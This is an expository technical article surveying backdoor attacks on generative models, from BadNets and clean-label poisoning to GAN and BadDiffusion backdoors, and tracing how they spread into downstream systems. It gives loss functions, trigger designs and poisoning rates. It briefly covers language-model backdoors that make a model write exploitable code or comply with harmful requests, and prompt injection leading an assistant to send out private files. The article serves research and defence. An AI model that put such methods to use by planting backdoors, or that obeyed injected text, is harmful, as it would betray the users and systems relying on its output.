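# Backdoor attacks on generative models and how they spread into downstream systems

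## Backdoors, generative models and the systems built on them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses. Otherwise the model works normally, so ordinary testing gives its user no reason to suspect it. Generative models produce images, text, code or actions, and other people's software may depend on that output, so a backdoor can cause harm in a system the attacker never touched.

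Suppose a small team wants to train a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories) to sort photographs into ten categories, including golf balls, but has too few photographs. The team downloads a free image generator, which its publisher has trained to add a faint pattern to every golf ball it generates. The team generates hundreds of pictures for each category and trains the classifier on these and its own photographs. The generated pictures look right and have correct labels. The classifier does slightly better on test photographs than one trained without them, and the team ships it. But the classifier has also learned to associate the pattern with golf balls, so a stranger who adds the pattern to a photograph of something else can often get it classified as a golf ball. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) carried out this attack as an experiment in *Data-Chain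 Backdoor*, playing both the publisher and the team.

### The first classifier backdoors

Much of the vocabulary for such attacks comes from work on classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who cannot afford to train a neural network and hands the job to an outside trainer. The user specifies the architecture, receives the trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and checks the network's accuracy on validation data the trainer never had. A malicious trainer wants the network to pass that check but fail on inputs with a secret property, called the trigger. The output the attacker wants when the trigger is present is called the payload.

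Their simplest experiment used handwritten digits. The attacker copied some of the training images, added a small bright mark in one corner of each copy, changed the labels, and trained the network on the originals and the altered copies together. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. In one version the payload was the next digit up, so a marked 3 should be read as a 4. The backdoored network misread 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the altered images, and gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of marked digits. This last figure is the attack success rate (ASR), which measures how often the payload appears when the trigger is present. A poisoning rate of 10% was enough, and raising it made the trigger more reliable but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images. Someone who runs the training can alter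 that large a share of the data, but someone who only contributes data would find it much harder.

One can picture the backdoored network as two networks side by side, one reading the digit and one looking for the mark, with a final layer that picks between them. The user has fixed the architecture, though, so the attacker has to fit both jobs into a single set of weights. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, turned this picture into a definition. Let $B(x)$ equal 1 if input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. A backdoored model $\theta^*$ then performs two tasks:

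$$\theta^*(x) = y \ \text{ if } B(x)=0, \qquad \theta^*(x) = y^* \ \text{ if } B(x)=1,$$

where $y$ is the correct output and $y^*$ the attacker's. Nothing in the definition requires the attacker to alter the input. The trigger can be a feature that occurs naturally, such as a person's name in a film review, which makes the model rate every review containing it as positive. Such inputs do have to be rare. The two tasks contradict each other wherever the trigger occurs, and a common trigger would drag down the accuracy that the user measures.

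Gu and colleagues then attacked a detector for American traffic signs, using stickers as triggers. With each of three stickers, the backdoored network classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, close to the honest network's 90.0%. But with one of the stickers, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user would probably have noticed by comparing each category with an honest model. In a further test, the backdoor was meant to produce any wrong label, and accuracy on stickered signs dropped to 1.3%. The honest network scored 82.0% on the same stickered signs, eight points below its clean score. Attack success rates should be reported with this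 comparison, because stickers lower accuracy even without a backdoor.

In all these experiments the attacker changed labels, so anyone who looked through the data could have found a marked 3 labelled as a 4. Clean-label poisoning avoids such mismatches by putting the trigger only on examples that already belong to the attacker's chosen category, as with the golf balls. Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

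### Attacks that resemble backdoors

Data poisoning means tampering with training examples, and it need not produce a backdoor. Early attackers of spam filters sent spam full of words from legitimate mail until the filters began to block legitimate mail too, a drop in performance that a filter's operator can see. Other poisoning attacks change a model's answers on a few inputs chosen in advance, with no trigger that would work on new ones. A backdoor, by contrast, leaves measured accuracy roughly intact and works on inputs created after training. An attacker can also create one without poisoned data by editing the model's weights directly.

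An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Researchers have found single patterns that fool an untampered classifier when laid over many different pictures. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern is a weaker attack than this, because the attacker must interfere with the model as well as the input. But a backdoor attacker can choose any trigger, such as a Post-it note or an ordinary phrase, whereas the look of an adversarial pattern is determined by a computation on the victim model. Gu and colleagues also expect backdoors to outlast any cure for adversarial examples, since neural networks are partly meant to give special treatment to some property of the input.

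Prompt injection attacks a language model at run time. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of its operator's. This works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The attack does not change the weights, and removing the hostile text ends it. A backdoor is in the weights, so anyone who copies them also copies the backdoor. The two attacks can be hard to tell apart from outside. If an assistant opens a document and then sends private files to a stranger, the document may have contained an injected instruction or a backdoor trigger, and a log of the assistant's actions may not show which.

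Malicious code hidden in a model file is ordinary malware. Some storage formats let a file run code when a program loads it, and researchers have found such malicious files on public model hubs. The code can do damage before the model produces any output, but a scanner can search the file for it. A backdoor consists only of weights, each of which looks normal on its own, so there is no malicious code for a scanner to find. Vassilev and colleagues therefore consider vulnerability scanning of model files useful against some supply-chain risks, but call for new methods to detect poisoned models.

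### How the generators work

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a noise vector $z$, a list of random numbers, into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones. Training continues until, ideally, the generated images have the same statistics as the training set. The user keeps only the generator and draws a new $z$ for each image. In the basic version, $z$ is the only input, so a trigger has to be a special kind of noise.

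A diffusion model learns to undo damage. As Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, set out in their survey, training starts from a real picture $x_0$ and adds random noise in $T$ steps, often a thousand, until nothing of the picture remains. After $t$ steps it has become

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ learns to predict the noise from the damaged picture. To make a new image, the user starts from pure noise $x_T$ and applies the network again and again. Each denoising step removes a part of the predicted noise and turns $x_t$ into $x_{t-1}$. Text-to-image models also feed an encoding $c$ of the user's prompt into every step, which makes the predictor $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$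 and gives an attacker a second place to put a trigger.

A language model produces text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, $p(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$. Software picks a token, appends it and repeats the process. Developers pre-train the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set chosen for some purpose. Program code and the commands of an agent (a program that uses a model's output to take actions towards a goal) are also strings of tokens. A backdoor in a language model is therefore a shift in the next-token probabilities when the trigger is among the preceding tokens.

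Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can train on text the teacher generated, or it can learn to match the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities at each position, which carries more information than the single token generated there. The student need not inherit any of the teacher's weights, and when it doesn't, the teacher can affect it only through these outputs.

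### Who can plant a backdoor

An attacker who contributes training data has the least control, because they cannot choose the training procedure and may never learn how much of the poisoned material survived filtering. But developers of large generators collect material from all over the web, and some datasets circulate as lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content. Fine-tuning data and human ratings of a model's answers may also come from many outsiders.

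Whoever trains or fine-tunes the model can do far more. In *BadNets*, the trainer can alter the data, change the training procedure or set weights by hand, and can test the backdoor before handing the model over. Fine-tuning an existing generator can take few resources. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), which proposes a defence for diffusion models, lists attacks that exploit personalisation, techniques for adding a new subject to an image generator using a handful of pictures.

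An honest trainer can also plant a backdoor unknowingly by using somebody else's code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tampered only with the code that computes the loss, a measure of the model's error that training tries to reduce. Their version created poisoned examples during training. The attacker never has access to the data or the finished model, so guarding the training data doesn't prevent the attack. In 2020 they found that the tests accompanying three popular code libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value.

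An attacker can also take a clean model, alter its weights and publish the result. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes one method, EvilEdit, that needs no training or data. It modifies a small number of parameters in the layers through which the prompt influences the image. Users could detect a substituted file by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, with the published one. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained image models, which offered 39 models. They found 22 linked model pages that gave no hash. For one popular model, the hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. They suspected that the model's author had updated the file but not the hash, though an attacker's substitution would have looked the same. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher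 posted, so it gives no protection if the publisher is the attacker.

### Three routes downstream

An upstream model is a generator whose outputs or weights other people use, and a downstream system is whatever they build with them. A backdoor can pass from the model to the system through outputs used at run time, outputs used as training data, or the weights.

At run time, a program acts on the generator's output. It may insert the output into a web page, or build a command from it and execute that command without human involvement. An agent does this in a loop, feeding the result of each action back to the model as new input. The attacker must put the trigger in the input or wait for it to occur there, and the payload then needs to appear in the output only once. Taking the generator out of service prevents further attacks by this route but does not reverse anything the program has already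 done.

The golf-ball classifier shows how training data can carry a backdoor from one model to another. The generator's payload, a faint pattern, became the classifier's trigger. The team used ordinary prompts, since a category name was enough to produce the pattern. Deleting the generator would not remove the backdoor from the classifier, whose own weights now contain the association. However, the backdoor could spread only if the generator reproduced the pattern faithfully, any filtering of the pictures missed it, and the classifier learned it during training. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes the evidence for this kind of propagation as still heavily centred on diffusion models, and leaves open whether it also holds for flow-based generators, which are closely related. Distillation can spread a backdoor in the same way, with a teacher model's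 outputs in place of the synthetic pictures.

Reuse of weights is the oldest of the three in this literature. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored detector for American signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. A network derived from a backdoor-free American detector scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor survived in weakened form. The attacker needed only a wrong answer of any kind, but the network still classified most stickered signs correctly. Amplifying the neurons that respond to the sticker before retraining lowered accuracy on stickered signs to 45.1% and on clean signs to 68.3%. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from this amplified version. For generators, Vassilev and colleagues cite later work in which backdoors in pre-trained models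 persisted through users' fine-tuning and through additional safety training.

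## How a backdoor in a generator differs from one in a classifier

The attacker who backdoored the traffic-sign detector could make it report the wrong sign, but only a sign on its list. *CUBA* (2025), which proposes an attack without a fixed target, describes all earlier classifier backdoors as binding one trigger to one predetermined result. This is a little too broad, because Gu and colleagues had already trained a sign detector to give any wrong label. But most defences do assume that every input with the trigger will get the same wrong label. This assumption makes the search manageable, since a classifier with ten labels has only ten such payloads and a defender can look for each in turn.

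Unlike a classifier, a generator has no fixed list of labels, so an attacker can target any picture, text or command the model can produce, or a general tendency in its output.

### What the payload can be

In *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences for diffusion models, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sort attackers' targets in these models into five types, compared with one for classifiers. Suppose a user asks for a dog on a beach and the prompt contains the trigger. The model may return a fixed image unrelated to the request, or draw the dog correctly but add a small patch. It may also replace the dog with a cat, add an object the user never mentioned, or draw the requested scene in a style the attacker picked.

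*Tuning Just Enough* (2026), which targets text-to-image models with several text encoders, uses four types of attack. Two of them, replacing an object and changing the style, appear in both classifications. The third changes the action, so the dog might sleep when the user asked for it to run. The fourth replaces the whole prompt with one the attacker wrote. It resembles the fixed-image attack but leaves different evidence, because the model still starts from fresh noise and draws a new picture of the attacker's scene for each request.

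The payload of a backdoor in a generator can be a whole distribution of outputs. *Backdoor Sentinel* mentions TrojDiff, an attack that can target a single image, a category, or images unlike anything in the training data. In *UFID*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) add abstract concepts, such as erotic images, and cite this variety as one reason detectors built for image classifiers do not transfer to generators. A defender who looks for a repeated image would find a fixed target but could easily miss an abstract concept.

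Attacks on text generators vary as much. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests three payloads: a fixed string at the start of the reply, a refusal to answer, and the substitution of one category of thing for another. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists earlier attacks that steer the sentiment of a reply or make the model write exploitable code, and one in which the trigger makes the model comply with any harmful request. In that last attack, the user's request determines the text rather than the attacker, and the payload is the absence of a refusal. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorLLM*, still describe open-ended generation as underexplored compared with vision and classification.

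### Where the trigger can be

An image classifier takes a picture, so the trigger has to be in the picture. Generators take several kinds of input, and the benchmark by Lin and colleagues covers diffusion models that take a prompt and ones that don't.

A trigger in the noise is a pattern added to the random starting point. Software draws this noise for ordinary users, so the attacker needs some control over that software or over a service that accepts noise from outside. A trigger in the prompt, such as a word or phrase, is easier to deliver because it can come from a customer, a web page or a template that many people copy. Some language models also accept pictures, and the trigger in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* is a black square of 20 by 20 pixels in the picture that accompanies the user's question.

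This variety of inputs complicates defence. A defender can test a suspicious input by changing it slightly and seeing whether the output changes. Guan and colleagues point out that a defender can add a little random noise to a noise input, but not to a prompt, which consists of discrete words. They therefore appended random phrases to prompts.

Some attacks need no special input from the user. In one, the generator marked every golf ball, and the mark became the classifier's trigger. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) studies the same route. The earlier point that triggers have to be rare applies when the attacker's output contradicts the correct one, as when a classifier labels a stop sign a speed limit. An ordinary prompt like "golf ball" can work here because a golf ball with a faint pattern on it is still an acceptable picture of a golf ball.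 Many outputs are correct for a given prompt, so the attacker can use a subset of them without making the generator any worse at its job.

### Testing without an answer key

A user can test a classifier on labelled examples and at least catch a careless attack, such as the one that lowered accuracy on speed-limit signs. The test works because each example has one right answer.

A request for a picture of a dog on a beach, a product review or a function that sorts a list has no single right answer. Developers therefore tend to judge image generators by statistics over thousands of pictures. Lin and colleagues report a common one, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of the features that a pre-trained image network extracts from real and generated pictures. A low FID means that the two sets of pictures are similar overall, but it does not show that any one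 picture matches its prompt. A faint mark on the pictures in one category may hardly change the FID.

Generated code can pass a user's tests and still be unsafe to expose to the internet. Opinions are even harder to check. If a model praises a company whenever a certain phrase occurs in the prompt, each reply may be a defensible view of the company, and the bias appears only when someone compares many replies with and without the phrase.

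Measuring the attack itself is harder too. A program can compute a classifier's ASR by counting labels, and it can count replies that begin with a fixed string almost as easily. But deciding whether a picture is in the attacker's style or a review is too kind takes judgment, and Lin and colleagues found that two automatic graders could give different success rates for the same attack. They also measured how well the output followed the rest of the prompt. Some attacks had a high ASR but lost much of what the user had asked for, while others kept the user's scene but produced the payload less often. A user would probably notice the first kind sooner, even though it counts as the stronger attack when ranked by ASR.

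As with the stickered signs, the ASR needs a baseline, because a model with no backdoor will sometimes write a favourable review or draw a cat. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* reports how often the payload appears with the trigger and how often it appears without it, which is called the false trigger rate. If 80% of triggered replies are favourable, we can't judge the attack without knowing whether 5% or 75% of other replies are favourable too.

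### Outputs that outlast the request

A program often uses a classifier's label immediately and then discards it, whereas people save the pictures a generator makes, publish its articles and merge its code into products. The output usually does not include the trigger, so a colleague who opens a program file a year later sees a vulnerable function but has no record of the phrase that produced it. Even if the company has replaced the model by then, the function still runs, perhaps in several products whose developers copied it.

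This persistence helps defenders in one respect, because a reviewer can re-examine stored outputs with a better scanner or after news of an attack. Without a record of which model produced which file, though, a company that learns of a backdoor would have to examine everything it made while the model was in use.

### Triggers in directions that clean data do not use

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) give a mathematical explanation, covering both generators and classifiers, of why a model can learn an attacker's rule without getting worse at everything else. Their attacker can alter only the training data. For a share $\rho$ of the examples (the poisoning rate), the attacker adds the same shift $\eta$ to the input $x$ and replaces the output $y$ with one of their choosing. The model then trains on the clean and poisoned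 examples together.

Under one definition, a backdoor attack succeeds if the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks as fast with more training data as an unpoisoned model's error does on clean inputs. For generators, the error is the average discrepancy between the output distribution the model has learned for an input and the one it should have learned. On triggered inputs, the attacker's distribution counts as the correct one.

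Now suppose that clean inputs do not vary at all in some direction. In a set of photographs with a black frame, for instance, the corner pixel has the same value every time. The theorem states that any shift along such a direction gives a successful attack, however small the shift is. The proof is short. A shifted input has a value in that direction which no clean input has, so clean and triggered inputs never coincide. At any clean input $x$, the poisoned data therefore contain only clean examples, and the share $\rho$ cancels:

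$$P_{\text{poisoned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,P_{\text{clean}}(x,y)}{(1-\rho)\,P_{\text{clean}}(x)} = P_{\text{clean}}(y \mid x).$$

The attacker's examples have not changed the correct answer for anybody else. A model that learns the poisoned data well will do well on both kinds of input, with errors bounded by

$$r_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{r_{\text{poisoned}}}{1-\rho}, \qquad r_{\text{triggered}} \lesssim \frac{r_{\text{poisoned}}}{\rho},$$

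where $r_{\text{poisoned}}$ is the model's error on the mixture and $\lesssim$ allows for a constant factor. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the bound on clean inputs is only about 1% higher than the error on the mixture. The bound on triggered inputs is of the order of a hundred times that error. Rare poison thus costs the attacker reliability and leaves the user's ordinary results almost untouched.

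One can describe a prompt by counting how often each possible string occurs in it. Adding a string that no clean prompt contains then moves the prompt in a direction in which clean prompts do not vary. Prompts offer many such directions. The theorem does not cover triggers that are common phrases, because clean prompts contain them too. It also does not cover triggers in the starting noise of a diffusion model, because that noise varies equally in every direction. An attacker can still separate triggered noise from clean noise, since slight shifts in thousands of pixels add up to a large distance, but the argument then has to allow for some overlap between the two.

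For classifiers, Wang and colleagues worked out how much the overlap matters. If the inputs of two classes follow Gaussian distributions that vary in every direction, the best trigger lies along the direction of least variance, and its squared length must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples. More data makes a model trained on clean data more accurate, so the attacker needs a larger shift to match that accuracy. In a simulation with 100 training points and a poisoning rate of 20%, the model made the fewest errors on triggered inputs when the trigger lay along the direction of lower variance, as the theory predicts.

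The theorem for generators rests on strong assumptions. The trigger has to apply the same shift to every input, which excludes triggers such as a writing style. The learner has to learn the mixture of clean and poisoned data as quickly as it would learn clean data. This is doubtful when the shift is tiny, because the model would have to change its output abruptly between two nearly identical inputs. The poisoning rate also has to stay fixed as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when the rate shrinks towards zero, though that case matters most for models trained on much of the web. *TooBad* (2026) explores this case experimentally, with an attack on diffusion models that optimises the trigger first and aims to work at a very low poisoning rate.

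*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* describes a small experiment with a generator, a diffusion model trained to draw handwritten digits on request. The training data included an eleventh label whose pictures were 7s with a square in the corner. The model drew the marked 7s for the new label and normal digits for the old ones, with a mean squared error below 0.01 in both cases. But no clean example used the eleventh label, so the experiment had the required separation built in. The abstract on the conference's page extends the analysis to large language models, but this experiment provides no direct evidence about them.

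### From the trigger to the harm

Even a backdoor that the model has learned perfectly does harm only if other things happen as well. When a program acts on a generator's output, four events have to occur. The trigger arrives ($T$), the generator emits the payload ($E$), the payload passes whatever checks the system applies ($C$), and the next component acts on it ($A$). The probability that a request leads to harm in this way is

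$$P(\text{harm}) = P(T)\; P(E \mid T)\; P(C \mid T, E)\; P(A \mid T, E, C).$$

The second factor is the upstream attack success rate (ASR), the number that papers on backdoors most often report. An example with invented numbers shows how little one can conclude from it. Suppose a company's assistant handles 200,000 requests for code changes a month. An attacker can choose between a conspicuous payload, which the model has learned well, and a subtle one, which it produces less reliably.

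| Invented example | Conspicuous payload | Subtle payload |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger arrives | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Generator emits payload (upstream ASR) | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Payload passes review | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Deployment tool installs the change | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of harm per request | 0.0000225 | 0.00009 |
| Expected harmful changes per month | 4.5 | 18 |

With the conspicuous payload, an ASR of 90% leads to harm in about one request in 44,000, so treating the ASR as the risk of using the assistant would greatly overstate that risk. The subtle payload has a third of the ASR but does four times as much damage because reviewers miss it more often, so ranking the two attacks by ASR would put them in the wrong order.

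The ASR can also understate the danger because it describes one attempt, and an attacker who can send requests may try as often as they like. If the trigger is present every time, the subtle payload gets through with probability 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 9%. After 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.91^{50}$, about 99%. One success may be enough if the change gives the attacker a way into the company's systems, or if other teams copy the code.

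False triggers add to the total. If the subtle payload also appears in one of every 10,000 requests without the trigger, that adds about 20 payloads a month. Of these, 6 reach deployment if the later steps let them through at the same rate as triggered ones. The ASR excludes these payloads because it is measured only on triggered requests.

The later factors are hard to estimate because each applies only to the cases that got through the earlier steps. A reviewer who catches 95% of ordinary programming mistakes may catch far fewer weaknesses designed to pass review, so a company would have to test its checks on realistic payloads instead of putting its usual detection rate into the formula. The formula also applies only to outputs that a program uses one at a time. It doesn't cover a classifier trained on generated pictures, which learns from thousands of them together, or a generator that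 marks every golf ball, which has no triggered requests over which to compute an ASR.

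## How backdoors are planted in image generators and language models

The upstream ASR depends on how well the generator has learned its backdoor. A backdoored model has two tasks: to produce the payload when the trigger is present and normal output when it is absent. Most attacks on generators use a training loss with one term for each task. The attacks differ in where the trigger enters the model and in how much of the training the attacker controls.

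### Autoencoders and GANs

In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) presented what they call the first backdoor attack on autoencoders and GANs. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. Some companies use autoencoders to detect fraud, because an autoencoder trained on ordinary transactions tends to reconstruct unusual ones badly. An attacker who controls the reconstruction could get past this check.

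In their experiment, the attacker trained the autoencoder on normal pictures and, in some batches, on pictures with a small coloured square. For pictures with the square, the loss compared the output with the attacker's chosen target instead of the input. One target was the negative of the input. On photographs of faces, the backdoored network reconstructed clean pictures with a mean squared error of 0.0031, only 0.00042 more than a clean network. On pictures with the square, its output differed from the negative by 0.0036.

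For GANs, the attacker put the trigger in the noise vector, by setting a single entry to an extreme value that ordinary sampling would never produce. The attacker also trained the generator $G$ against two discriminators. One of them, $D$, compared its output on ordinary noise $z$ with normal training pictures. The other, $D^*$, compared its output on triggered noise $z^*$ with pictures of the attacker's choice. The generator tried to maximise

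$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(G(z))\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D^*(G(z^*))\big].$$

The payloads were subsets of the normal output. With the trigger, a generator of handwritten digits produced only 0 to 4, and a generator of faces produced only women. No single picture would look strange, but a dataset made from them would be biased. On ordinary noise, the backdoored generators' FID was 0.8% worse than a clean GAN's for digits and 1% to 2% better for the other two datasets.

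This attack requires training a GAN from scratch, which is expensive and often fails. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, showed that an attacker can start from somebody else's finished generator $G$. The attacker makes a copy $G^*$, picks a noise vector $z^*$ and a target picture $x^*$, and trains the copy to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_z\,\|G^*(z) - G(z)\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\|G^*(z^*) - x^*\|^2 .$$

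The copy has to match the original generator on ordinary noise and produce the target on $z^*$. $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two requirements. The attacker needs no training data, because the original generator provides the correct output for every ordinary $z$.

Two simpler methods have drawbacks. In the first, the attacker mixes target pictures into the training data, but these pictures had to make up at least 10% of the data, and training became unstable. The targets also turn up in ordinary output, because nothing in the data ties them to a particular noise vector. Diffusion models can even reproduce a poisoned pattern more often than it occurs in their training data, an effect called trigger amplification that matters when their output is used as training data. In the second method, the attacker adds a branch to the program that checks for $z^*$ and switches to a second generator.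 This works perfectly, but anyone who inspects the architecture can see the branch.

Rawat and colleagues also attacked StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces that took more than 41 days to train on one graphics processor. They replaced one layer with a larger one and trained only that layer, so that one 512-dimensional noise vector produced a stop sign. The attack took less than a day on the same type of processor. It made the model about 18% larger and changed the pixels of ordinary faces by just over 2% on average.

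### Why random samples almost never show the payload

A careful user might generate many pictures and look for odd ones. If a share $p$ of noise vectors leads to a suspicious picture, the chance of finding at least one in $N$ draws is $1-(1-p)^N$. This is at most $Np$, so the user will probably find none if $p$ is much smaller than $1/N$.

Rawat and colleagues proved that $p$ is above zero under fairly general conditions. A neural network is a continuous function, so noise vectors very close to $z^*$ must give pictures close to the target. If the target is clearly different from all normal pictures, the outputs from a small region around $z^*$ look wrong. The proof requires $z^*$ to lie within the range of ordinary noise. The result gives the defender little help, because the attacker can make this region tiny by training the output to change abruptly near $z^*$.

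Even a region that sounds large can have almost no probability. Suppose every noise vector with only positive entries revealed the backdoor. Each entry is positive half the time, so with 128 entries, a common number, $p = 2^{-128}$, or about $3\times10^{-39}$. The probability of drawing at least one such vector in a million tries is about $3\times10^{-33}$. A draw is even less likely to land in the region around a single trigger. Two random noise vectors with 100 entries are typically about 14 units apart, and a draw hardly ever lands much closer than that to a point fixed in advance.

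Experiments support this. Rawat and colleagues drew a million pictures from each generator and recorded the smallest squared distance to the attacker's target. For digits, this distance was 1,820 with a clean generator and 1,814 with the backdoored copy. Some attacks that trained a generator from scratch reduced the distance more. The two-discriminator method of Salem and colleagues, for instance, reduced it from 1,078 to 337 on small colour photographs. Even then, none of the million pictures resembled the target, and a user who doesn't know the target can't compute the distance. A gradient search for a suitable $z$ recovered the target from most of the backdoored generators, but it also needed the target picture, and it failed on two generators that the attacker had enlarged.

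The same rarity means the attacker needs a way to get $z^*$ into the generator. An insider might control the noise directly. Rawat and colleagues also suggest that the attacker could publish demonstration code with the model. Such code often sets the random-number generator to a fixed state, so the attacker knows which vectors it will draw and can make one of them the trigger. They add that a company might have to withdraw a generator capable of producing illegal pictures even if nobody had ever triggered the backdoor.

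### BadDiffusion

A GAN turns noise into a picture in one pass, but a diffusion model may need a thousand denoising steps, and a backdoor has to steer all of them towards the payload. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced BadDiffusion, an attack that does this.

Ordinary training turns a picture $x_0$ into $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, which by the last step is almost pure noise. The attacker adds a second process that starts from the payload picture $y$ and ends somewhere else. Let $r$ be a normal training picture with the trigger pasted on, such as a face with a particular pair of glasses. The altered process is

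$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \big(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

At the start this is just the payload $y$. As $t$ grows, the payload fades out and the trigger $r$ fades in under the noise, until only $r$ plus noise remains. A network that has learned to reverse this process will turn noise containing the trigger into the payload.

But the attacker doesn't control the software that runs the model. The user's software performs the ordinary denoising step, which is, apart from a little fresh noise,

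$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right).$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise added in step $t$, $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to $t$. The attacker can change only the prediction $\epsilon_\theta$. To find out what the network should predict for a triggered input, subtract $r$ from both sides of the altered process:

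$$x'_t - r = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(y-r) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

This is the ordinary process applied to the picture $y-r$. The ordinary step therefore denoises $x'_t - r$ correctly if it uses the true noise $\epsilon$. Adding $r$ back gives

$$x'_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x'_t - \big(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\big)\,r - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon\right).$$

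The user's step has no separate term for $r$, so the network has to include it in its noise prediction. The two steps agree if the network predicts

$$\epsilon + k_t\,r, \qquad k_t = \frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\beta_t}.$$

With the usual small values of $\beta_t$, the factor $k_t$ is about one half in the noisiest steps and shrinks towards zero as the picture becomes clear. The network treats part of the trigger picture as noise, and the user's software removes a little of it at every step.

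The training loss combines the two cases:

$$L = \begin{cases}\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2 & \text{for clean examples,}\\[4pt] \|\epsilon + k_t\,r - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t)\|^2 & \text{for poisoned examples.}\end{cases}$$

Clean examples contribute the same loss as they would in a model without a backdoor. Poisoned examples need a different noising process and a different target, so this attacker must control the training code, not just add images to someone else's dataset.

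Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public model that generates small colour pictures. The table gives their results for a grey-box trigger and a payload picture they call "Corner". Structural similarity compares the triggered output with the payload and is 1 when the two images are identical.

| Poisoning rate | FID without trigger (lower is better) | Mean squared error of payload | Structural similarity to payload |
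|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.83 | 0.106 | 0.001 |
| 5% | 9.92 | 0.053 | 0.420 |
| 10% | 10.98 | 0.0026 | 0.964 |
| 20% | 12.86 | 0.00015 | 0.996 |
| 50% | 20.10 | 0.00002 | 0.997 |
| 90% | 55.42 | 0.000004 | 0.997 |

Poisoning more of the training data made the model reproduce the payload more accurately but, from 5% upwards, made ordinary pictures worse. Chou and colleagues call a rate of 5% sufficient in most settings, but at that rate the triggered output was still far from the payload. Their results better support rates of 10% to 20%. However, when they trained a model from scratch, with eight times as many passes through the data, a 5% rate produced output with a similarity of 0.999 to the payload.

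The effect on picture quality also depends on the trigger. With a picture of a stop sign as the trigger and the same payload, the FID stayed between 7.8 and 8.9 at poisoning rates from 5% to 90%. Backdoored models often scored better than the original model's 14.83, and it is unclear why. Extra training might explain it, so the right comparison is a model fine-tuned only on clean pictures. The paper reports an FID of about 28.59 for that model and calls it better than the original, although a higher FID is worse.

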